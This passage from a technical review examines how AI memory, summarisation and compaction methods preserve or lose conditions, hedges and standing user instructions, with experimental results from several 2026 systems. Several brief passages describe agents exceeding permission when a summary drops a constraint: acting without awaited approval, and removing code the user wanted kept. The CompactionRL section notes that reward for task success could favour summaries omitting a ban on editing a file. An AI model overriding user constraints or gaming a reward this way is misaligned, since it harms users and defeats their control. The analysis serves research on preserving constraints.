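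Under the paper's definition, a constraint lasts until the user revises or revokes it or until its scope ends. But the published procedure only adds new entries to the register and skips duplicates, with no step for removing or replacing anything. Suppose the user says "don't delete anything until I confirm" and later writes "OK, go ahead and delete those". The second message is a request about the current task, so the small model should leave it out of the register. After compaction, the register still contains the ban on deletion, and the permission survives only if the summary mentions it. If it doesn't, the assistant would probably ask again, which is annoying but safer than deleting without permission.

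Revoked preferences and contradictory instructions cause similar problems. If the user asks for metric units and later for imperial, the register may contain both, and the model has to infer that the later one applies. The 15 test constraints include one against asking for confirmation before making changes and another requiring the assistant to wait for approval. The researchers inserted only one constraint per conversation, so these two never appeared together.

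This design doesn't cover the insurance example. The 30-day condition is in the assistant's message at turn 3, and the small model's prompt includes an instruction not to extract anything from the assistant's messages.

### Recording what a conclusion rests on

Both designs above store text, and a model has to work out what the text implies when circumstances change. A truth maintenance system is a program that calculates this exactly. It records which statements support which others, so it can determine what no longer holds when one of them fails. In the version Jon Doyle described in 1979, every statement has a single status, "in" if the system currently accepts it and "out" if not, and the accepted statements have to be consistent with one another.

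de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, gives each statement a label instead, which lists the sets of assumptions under which the statement holds. TU Wien's *Foundations of Data and Knowledge-based Systems* states the definition precisely. Let J be the recorded rules and facts, and let E be a set of assumptions. A statement n holds in E if n can be derived from E and J together. The label of n consists of such sets, leaving out any set that leads to a contradiction. It is enough to list the smallest ones, because adding an assumption to a set that already supports n makes no difference unless it creates a contradiction.

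The insurance example needs only four statements:

- R: The homeowner reported the damage within 30 days.
- W: The insurer has waived the deadline.
- C: The policy covers the damage to the house.
- P: The insurer will pay without a late-claim review.

Suppose that either of two assumptions, R or W, is enough for C, and that P requires both C and R. The label of C is then {R}, {W}. To find the label of P, the program combines each of these sets with {R}, which gives {R} and {R, W}. The larger set is redundant, so the label of P is just {R}.

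| Statement | Label at first | After "day 45" | After "day 10" |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | {R} | no set left | { } |
| W | {W} | {W} | {W} |
| C | {R}, {W} | {W} | { } |
| P | {R} | no set left | { } |

If the homeowner says "day 45", R can't be true. The program records {R} as what de Kleer calls a nogood, a set of assumptions that leads to a contradiction, and removes every set containing R from the labels. P loses all its support. C is still supported by the assumption that the insurer waived the deadline, so the right answer is that the policy covers the house only if the insurer has done so. If the insurer then confirms that it hasn't, C loses its support too. De Kleer warns that an unsupported statement isn't necessarily false.

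If the homeowner says "day 10", R becomes a fact. R, C and P then hold without any assumptions, which is written as the empty set { }. At turn 20, a program could therefore check C's label to tell whether the condition had been discharged or dropped.

The same method handles sources that disagree. The Helsinki claim would hold under the assumption that the sales team is right, and the Berlin claim under the assumption that the account plan is right. The program would keep both claims, each with its own source, and record that the two assumptions can't both hold. It would reject only conclusions that depended on both. In Doyle's version, the program would have to choose one claim before it could continue.

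Labels can become very long. If a conclusion needs ten premises, and each premise has two separate grounds, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to list. Labels this long are unlikely in a chat about one insurance claim but quite possible in a project with thousands of linked decisions.

A more basic limit is that the program does not recognize the meaning of sentences, as Temple University's *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems* notes. The calculation is exact only for the links it receives, so if nobody records that C depends on R, adding "day 45" does not affect C. The labels also have no place for "probably", which would need a separate field.

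### Language models that supply the links

In 1979 a programmer or another program had to supply the links in a strict format. In several systems from 2026, a language model extracts the links from ordinary conversation and a program keeps track of them.

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to translate each message into one or more of eight operations, such as observing, hypothesizing, supporting or revising. A program then uses these operations to update a map of what each claim depends on. Before the assistant relies on a claim, the program can check, without using a model, that everything the claim depends on still stands. Finding everything that depends on a withdrawn statement took under half a millionth of a second, even after 2,000 turns.

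In one test, the system received a long list of facts, 35 to 40% of which were later replaced, and answered questions about the current ones. On questions that required linking several facts, five models answered 4 to 13% correctly with ordinary search and 64 to 74% when the program selected the facts. The program received the updates in the benchmark's structured form. Three models were also tested on the two shorter lists with GPT-4o extracting the updates from the text, and their accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points.

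In long open-ended conversations, which are messier than a numbered list of facts, the system scored 0.249 on questions where some premise had since been revised, compared with 0.202 for ordinary search. GPT-4o did all the extraction. On other questions there was no clear difference. Part of the reason may be that the models often misclassify what a message does. In a 13-turn scripted discussion among engineers, Claude Sonnet 4 identified the exact set of operations in 63% of turns. On the four turns that changed what the group believed, it scored 30% and GPT-4o scored 50%. Both models are old, and newer ones would presumably do better.

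The exact calculation also adds little accuracy when the links are already known. In 64 test scenarios with correct links, the program found every affected step. GPT-4o also found them all when given only the relevant chain of about 550 tokens, and it was exact on 61 of the 64 when given 51,000 tokens. The program is still faster, uses little compute and gives the same answer every time. Most of the work is in extracting the links. He and colleagues used about 495,000 tokens to process a 32,000-token list, and the shorter prompts saved that many tokens after about 15 questions.

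The other three systems come from overlapping teams led by Yiqi Wang. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Tether, a memory for agents that publish software. In a typical case, an agent checks a library and stores a note that the library passed. The library uses a model signed with a security key. Many sessions later, a user mentions that the key has been revoked. The note about the library is now wrong, but a search for the library won't find the message about the key.

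When an agent reaches a conclusion, it usually still has the reasons in view. Tether therefore has the model that writes the notes record exactly what each result depends on at that point. Whenever the agent later reads a note, a program follows these dependencies through the entire memory. If anything the result depends on, directly or indirectly, has failed or has a newer version, the agent sees the result as unsettled and has to check it again.

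| Memory | Failing items published, when the fault lay in something they depended on | Checks per request |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, check everything | 0% | 4.05 |
| Plain notes | 62% | 1.08 |
| Every earlier result discarded after any failure | 0.3% | about 3.4 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 2.54 |

With the links, the agent is about as safe as if it discarded every result, and it runs fewer checks. With plain notes it ran even fewer, but only because it trusted results that no longer held. Tether also withdrew 9.6% of the passing results that were still valid, always because something they depended on had a newer version.

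Its success depends heavily on the model that records the links. With the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B writing the notes and making the decisions, the agent published 30% of the failing items. Even with the original, stronger model, the rate rose when the dependency and the check came up in different sessions, to 9.4% when the user mentioned the dependency first and 22.1% when the user mentioned it afterward. Missing links explain nearly all of this. The agent published 40 of the 81 failing items with a missing link, but only 1 of the 370 with a complete chain of links. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent that must not make a single such mistake should still check everything.

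In a homeowner's conversation, the claim would often come before its condition, which is harder to handle. The assistant might store "the policy covers the damage" in March, and the homeowner might not forward the page with the deadline until April. The system would then have to add the deadline to the earlier note.

Tether also treats every dependency as necessary, so it has no equivalent of the waiver in the insurance example, which supports C even when R fails. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called StateGraph, in which each stored statement has a place for the conditions and the period in which it applies. To find links, a model takes pairs of statements that might be related and judges whether the second would still hold if the first were no longer true and everything else stayed the same. If it would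 not, the system records a strict dependency. If the second would only become doubtful, or has other support, the system records a weak one.

When a statement no longer holds, StateGraph withdraws the statements that strictly depend on it, unless a search finds other current support for them. It marks weakly dependent statements as "uncertain". In one example, a user is free on Friday afternoon, so a review at 3 p.m. is possible, and the agent plans to schedule it. If the user then mentions a flight on Friday afternoon, the system should withdraw the plan, even though nobody has said that the review is off.

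On 50 cases that the researchers wrote, StateGraph had an F1 score of 79.5% for finding the statements that a change had undermined, compared with 64.3% for the best existing memory system and 59.5% for a model given the full history. The rate at which StateGraph wrongly withdrew statements rose from 5.2% to 21.0% without the search for other support, and to 19.0% without the "would it still hold?" question. StateGraph used about 12,500 tokens and 92 seconds per case, compared with 3,500 tokens and 45 seconds for ordinary search.

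The links were much less accurate, with an F1 of 61.7%. The final score can be higher because a wrong link lowers it only if the link changes a statement's status. The evidence is preliminary, since Wang and colleagues no longer have a record of how many times they ran each test and did not check for statistical significance. The same model also proposes the links, tests them and searches for other support, so it can make the same mistake at each step.

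Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe *PACMI* as a truth maintenance system for memory in natural language. It never deletes a note, but marks each one as active, in need of verification, of historical interest only, or superseded. When a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the system stops using the old address for restaurant suggestions but can still use it to answer "Where did I live before?" Wang, Liu and colleagues supplied the correct links between notes by hand, so their test doesn't show whether a model could find them. When *PACMI* no longer passed changes along these links, errors rose from 3 to 11 in 300 answers, a difference that could be due to chance.

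All three papers introduce their own tests, and no outside group appears to have repeated them. The tests concern conclusions that were justified when stored and later lost their support. The claim about coverage, by contrast, has an open condition from the start, because at turn 3 nobody knows when the homeowner reported the damage. De Kleer's labels represent such a condition directly, but the experiments don't measure whether a language model would record it.

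### What each option costs and protects

The table compares these designs with keeping the original messages, which preserves every qualification as long as a search finds the right message.

| Design | Extra cost | What it preserves | What a model must still recognize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | Longer prompts | Exact wording | Which message matters to a new question |
| Labelled fields | A different prompt and slightly longer notes | Source and degree of certainty | That the claim was uncertain or second-hand |
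| Register of instructions | A small-model call for each user message | The user's standing instructions | Which instructions are meant to last, and when they end |
| Recorded dependencies | Model calls to find the links, then a fast program | What each conclusion rests on | The link itself, and the event that breaks it |

Labelled fields are the easiest to adopt because they need no additional model calls, but they preserve a note's wording without keeping it up to date. The register also adds little overhead and gives the best results for instructions, as long as users rarely change their minds. Recorded dependencies are worth the extra overhead mainly where conclusions build on one another and an outdated one can do damage. For a task with strict rules, such as tracking a budget, a solver-checked summary of the current state may be simpler.

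These designs can also be combined. A note from turn 3 might record the claim "the policy covers the damage", with "probably" as its certainty, "main house" as its scope, and a link to the open question of when the homeowner reported the damage. Learning the date would then settle the condition without changing the other two qualifications. But if the model that writes the note misses the condition, the structured format will make the error look more reliable than an ordinary sentence would.

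## Instructing, training and checking models to keep conditions

Structured notes protect a condition only after a model has recognized it. Developers can also try to change how the model writes, through instructions or training, or check its text before anything depends on it. Researchers have directly tested how instructions affect hedges. They have mostly judged training and checking by whether an agent finishes its task, which is much weaker evidence of whether conditions are kept.

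### Asking for the same certainty

Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one at a time, to their prompts for rewriting scientific findings. They first told the model to preserve the meaning of the text, then not to hallucinate, and finally to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." With all three instructions, the share of rewrites that changed the certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news-style rewrites, averaged over five models.

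The first two instructions reduced strengthened and weakened claims in about the same proportion, so the rewrites still leaned toward stronger claims. The third removed most of that lean. Without the instructions, the models strengthened 39.7% of the findings they rewrote as news and weakened 24.6%. With all three, they changed 41.9% of the findings, split roughly equally, so they strengthened about 21% and weakened about 21%. Most of the improvement therefore came from fewer strengthened claims.

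If 20 rewrites in 100 are too strong and another 20 are too weak by the same amount, the average change in certainty is zero, but 40 rewrites still give readers the wrong impression. A homeowner who reads "The policy covers the damage" isn't helped by someone else getting an overly cautious answer. The instruction probably makes a model more careful in general, without making it compare each rewrite with its source. Belem and colleagues conclude that prompting "rebalances errors rather than preventing them". This slightly understates the improvement in the news rewrites, where about a third of the errors disappeared. The judge may also have wrongly flagged some of the remaining 40%.

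An instruction that names what to preserve seems safer than a general request for accuracy, which made some models' summaries broader in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. But the researchers never tested the third sentence alone, and none of the three sentences mentions conditions or scope.

### A memory prompt that keeps doubt

Kwon tested a similar instruction for memory writes. The ordinary prompt told a model to extract durable facts as short standalone statements that a later agent could rely on, which could easily lead it to remove doubt. The alternative told it to keep any hedge, attribution or sign that a remark was casual or unverified, and to "never upgrade a tentative claim into a settled fact".

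When the notes were based on hearsay that Alice had become an admin, the alternative prompt cut the agent's wrong grants of access from 45% to 10% of requests. Escalations, in which the agent asks someone else, rose from 35% to 70%. Because both changes are 35 points, the prompt replaced wrong grants with escalations and left the number of other decisions the same. Escalating is the right outcome when the agent has only a rumor to go on.

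With this prompt, the model still wrote confident notes from confident, authoritative statements, and the agent acted on them without errors or escalations. The "unverified" labels described earlier did worse in this respect.

The test used only five pieces of hearsay, and the model still removed some hedges. Kwon also hasn't built the prompt into a working memory product. The prompt covers hedges and attributions but not "if" or "unless", so a model using it might keep "probably" in a note about the insurance policy and still lose the 30-day limit.

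### Instructions and timing for compaction

Developers can put a similar instruction in a compaction prompt. This helped in the compaction tests described earlier, but the summaries of long chats still lost most constraints.

Developers can also change when compaction happens. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic recommends compacting at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads and 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex ones, instead of waiting for the context window to fill. This is meant to avoid the loss of accuracy that comes with long inputs.

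It isn't obvious whether early compaction helps a constraint survive. In the same compaction tests, about 90% of constraints survived when an agent's conversation was 10,000 tokens long, and far fewer did at 100,000. But an agent that compacts every 10,000 tokens would do so about ten times over 100,000. If each round kept 90% of what was left, the share remaining would be

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

This is close to the 36% that gpt-oss-120b kept in a single late compaction using the prompt with a heading for constraints. Real losses vary more from one compaction to the next, but compacting early is unlikely to solve the problem on its own.

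### What a reward for finishing the task protects

Unlike instructions, reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. Several groups now train models this way to work from summaries. Their methods differ in what writes the summary, what earns a reward, and what text the program copies without summarizing.

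| Method | Who writes the summary | What the reward measures | What stays word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent | The model itself | Whether the final answer is correct | The question |
| ReSum | A separate model | Whether the final answer is correct | The question |
| CompactionRL | The model itself | Whether the task succeeded | System prompt and last few turns |
| SumOne | A separate small model | How well another model can rebuild the history | Instructions, task and recent turns |

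Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MemAgent*, had a model read long documents 5,000 tokens at a time. After each piece, it overwrote a memory of 1,024 tokens, and at the end it answered a question from that memory alone. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. To decide what to reinforce, training subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts from each attempt's own reward:

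advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Every memory the model wrote during an attempt gets the same advantage. No one grades the memories themselves.

This worked very well for facts needed to answer the question. The larger model answered 80.5% of questions correctly with 7,000 tokens of text and 71.1% with 3.5 million, which takes about 700 overwrites. Without reinforcement learning, accuracy fell substantially as the text grew. Placing half of the key facts at the very beginning and half at the very end did not consistently lower accuracy. So repeated rewriting need not destroy information. However, this model sees the question while it writes its memory, whereas a model that summarizes the homeowner's conversation has to predict what the homeowner will ask next.

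Suppose a model trains in the same way on the insurance conversation, but sees the question only afterwards. One attempt produces a memory with the 30-day condition and another produces one without it. Leaving "probably" aside, the scores would be:

| Training question | Score with the condition | Score without it | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How much is the deductible?" | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 |
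| "I reported it on day 10. Am I covered?" | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| "I reported it on day 45. Am I covered?" | 1 | 0 | +0.5 and −0.5 |

Only the last question trains the model to keep the condition. Even a question about coverage has no effect if the condition is met.

Training could also teach a model to drop conditions, because space is limited and keeping a condition can displace something else. Training favors keeping the condition only if the model would get more training questions wrong without it than without what it displaces. If one question in a hundred depends on a late report, three in a hundred depend on a contractor's phone number, and there is room for only one of the two, the model learns to keep the phone number.

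Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSum*, applied a similar reward to agents that search the web. A separate model, not the agent, condenses the history when it nears the context limit, and the agent continues from the original question plus the summary. Training teaches the agent to reason from summaries and, indirectly, to gather evidence that summarizes well. On a Chinese-language search test, the smallest agent's success rate rose from 8.2% to 13.7% with summaries and to 20.5% after training. The program copies the question unchanged, so any conditions in it are kept, but a summary can still omit a condition found during the search. Wu and colleagues leave quality control of the summaries to future work.

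In Li, Hou and colleagues' *CompactionRL* (2026), one model does the work and writes the summaries, and training rewards both based on the final result. Changing only the model that wrote the summaries, while keeping the same coding agent, raised the success rate from 49.0% to 55.5%. Training with this method raised success rates on two coding tests by 4.9 to 6.7 points, and the developers of the open model GLM-5.2 used it.

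Li and colleagues gave no separate reward for summary quality, because a hand-designed measure might not reflect which details help the agent continue. That makes sense only if success on the task is all that matters, because many side constraints don't help an agent continue, and some get in its way. If a user has forbidden changes to a file, and changing it is the easiest way to make the program pass its tests, a summary that omits the ban could earn a higher reward. The method also rebuilds the context without the user's original message, so a constraint in that message survives only if the summary includes it. The summary prompt lists the goal, completed actions, observations, errors, current state and next steps, but not constraints.

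A reward at the end of a long task also gives little information about a mistake near the beginning. CompactionRL gives an early summary less credit or blame the more text follows it. *MaxIM* (2026) adds rewards at each step because the final one is too sparse. *SuffiCE* (2026) describes jointly training models to act and summarize as promising but immature.

### Rewarding a summary for everything it keeps

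One way around the problem is to ignore the task altogether. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SUMONE*, hide about half of an agent's history and ask a second model to rebuild the hidden parts from the summary and whatever is still visible. A judge scores how much of the hidden text the second model recovered (recall) and how much of its reconstruction was right (precision). The summary's reward is

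R = average of (recall + precision) − λ × (summary length ÷ maximum length)

where λ sets the penalty for length. On a test of fixing software, an agent solved 59% of the tasks with these summaries, 56% with its own, and 63% with the full history.

In principle this reward protects a condition that no task ever tests. In practice, the protection is tiny. A 32,000-token history has about 62 blocks of 512 tokens, of which the program hides 31. A ten-token condition is about 2% of its block, so losing it lowers the average recall by

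0.02 ÷ 31 ≈ 0.0006

and only when its block is one of the hidden ones. A wrong reconstruction might cost a little precision too, but a model judge is unlikely to notice either. The reward treats "if the damage was reported within 30 days" as about as valuable as ten tokens of a web page's menu. Zhang and colleagues tested the summaries on coding, search and questions about past chats, without measuring hedges or conditions separately.

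An alternative is to include more tasks like the "day 45" question, where the right answer depends on a condition that a summary could drop. Belem and colleagues suggest a similar approach for hedges, with training that penalizes any change in certainty, but they have not tested it.

### Training models to hedge their own answers

Researchers have trained models to express uncertainty, but mainly about the models' own knowledge. A model may give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, yet state each one without expressing doubt. To address this, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, fine-tuned models on the models' own answers, adding hedges to reflect this variation but otherwise leaving the answers unchanged.

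*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports better results than Eikema's method when a model's confidence is low, which is when hedges matter most. A Llama model trained with Eikema's method still expressed the wrong level of confidence in those cases. With the newer method, expressed confidence matched actual confidence more consistently. The newer method averaged 0.82 on the paper's measure of faithfulness for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.83 for Qwen3 8B. A rewriting step then puts the model's confidence into words, using sample hedges for each level. Supplying 20 samples per level instead of 5 raised Llama's score from 0.77 to 0.82.

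*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also rewrites answers. It estimates how confident the model should be, looks up hedges that express that level of confidence, and has a model rewrite the answer with them.

These methods might help an assistant write a better sentence at turn 3, but preserving that sentence at turn 20 is a different task. Suppose a source expresses 60% certainty in a claim and the model is 90% confident in it. A faithful rewrite should express 60%, but a model that has learned to express its own confidence would aim for 90%, inflating the certainty. This may not happen much now, since Belem and colleagues found almost no link between models' own views and the changes the models made. However, training that strengthens the link could make rewrites worse.

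Repeated sampling also wouldn't reveal every lost hedge. If a model changes "may be present" to "are present" every time, its rewrites all agree, and a method that looks for disagreement would miss the change.

### Comparing a summary with the agent's next steps

Slipstream uses the agent's own behavior to check a summary. The agent keeps working from the full history while another process writes the summary. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken about two more steps on web searches, or four on coding tasks, without seeing it. Normally, an agent stops during compaction and then continues from the summary, so its later behavior already depends on the summary and can't show what is missing.

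A model judge then compares the summary with those steps. It gives one score out of 10 for whether the summary supports the same plan and another for whether it contains the facts the steps rely on. If the average is at least 7, the agent switches to the summary and keeps the new steps word for word. Otherwise, the program repairs the summary using the judge's explanation.

In one example from Chen and colleagues' paper, the user wanted to remove calls to a function from one file but leave them in another. In the summary, this became an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and an agent that followed it broke the program. An agent with the full history would have planned to leave the second file alone and start testing. A judge that sees this plan next to the summary has a good chance of spotting the conflict.

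On coding tasks, Slipstream raised success rates by 2.6 to 8.8 points over ordinary compaction. Running the summary in the background without the judge saved time but did not raise accuracy, so the judge's check appears to help. On web searches, the gains were 1.3 to 4.6 points. Judging by the percentages, that test probably had about 150 questions, so even the largest gain amounts to only seven questions. No single gain there is convincing, although Slipstream did better in all six comparisons. Even small judges of 2 and 3 billion parameters raised coding accuracy by 4.8 to 9.8 points with a 9-billion-parameter agent.

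The check can reveal a lost condition only if the agent uses it within those few steps, because the judge receives the summary and the steps but not the earlier conversation. If Summer Yue's agent had spent the next three steps reading emails, none of those steps would have depended on the instruction to wait, so a summary without it could have scored 10 out of 10. If the agent had written "I will list these for approval", the judge could have noticed the omission. The judge also can't detect the omission of a condition that the agent has already started to ignore, because the agent's steps will then agree with the faulty summary.

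Chen and colleagues argue that a short window is enough, because 88 to 100% of the errors they traced first showed up within three steps. But they counted each error from when it visibly changed what the agent did. If an agent loses an instruction not to delete files, the loss may not affect its actions for fifty steps and may then matter a great deal.

Averaging the two scores also lets some incomplete summaries pass. The judge's instructions assign an information score of 4 to 6 to a summary that lacks some key information the steps depend on. A summary with a perfect plan score and a 4 for information averages 7, so it passes.

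The method also suits agents that work alone better than it suits conversations. After answering the homeowner, an assistant has no next steps until the homeowner writes again. Slipstream's experiments measured only finished tasks, so we don't know how many user constraints it would preserve.

### Comparing a rewrite with its source

A more direct check would compare each rewrite with its source and reject it if a hedge or condition had changed. Belem and colleagues propose this for changes in certainty, either by rejecting bad rewrites or generating several and choosing the best. They haven't tested it, but their other results allow a rough estimate.

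Suppose 40 of 100 rewrites are distorted, as they were with the best prompt. An early version of their judge caught about 95% of deliberately altered sentences and wrongly flagged 13% of unaltered ones. With those rates, it would accept about 2 of the 40 distorted rewrites and 52 of the 60 good ones, so only

2 ÷ (2 + 52) ≈ 4%

of the accepted text would be distorted. This is optimistic, because the altered sentences were probably easier to spot than natural mistakes. It would also take a different judge, or human readers, to confirm the improvement, since the same judge can hardly grade its own selection.

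The model would then have to try again on the other 46, and might repeat its mistakes. The stronger wording is often its most probable choice, so attempts at the same sentence are likely to fail together. Four attempts would therefore probably all fail more often than the 2.6% expected if each independently had a 40% chance of distortion. A correction may also be lost in the next round of shortening, as Kwon's ten-session pilot showed.

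Besides comparing certainty, a check for conditions would need to find the original claim, test whether it entails the new version, and look for a later message showing that the condition no longer applies. Checking a single sentence takes one comparison, but for a 100,000-token history, a model would first have to list every condition in the text, much like the model that keeps a register of users' instructions.
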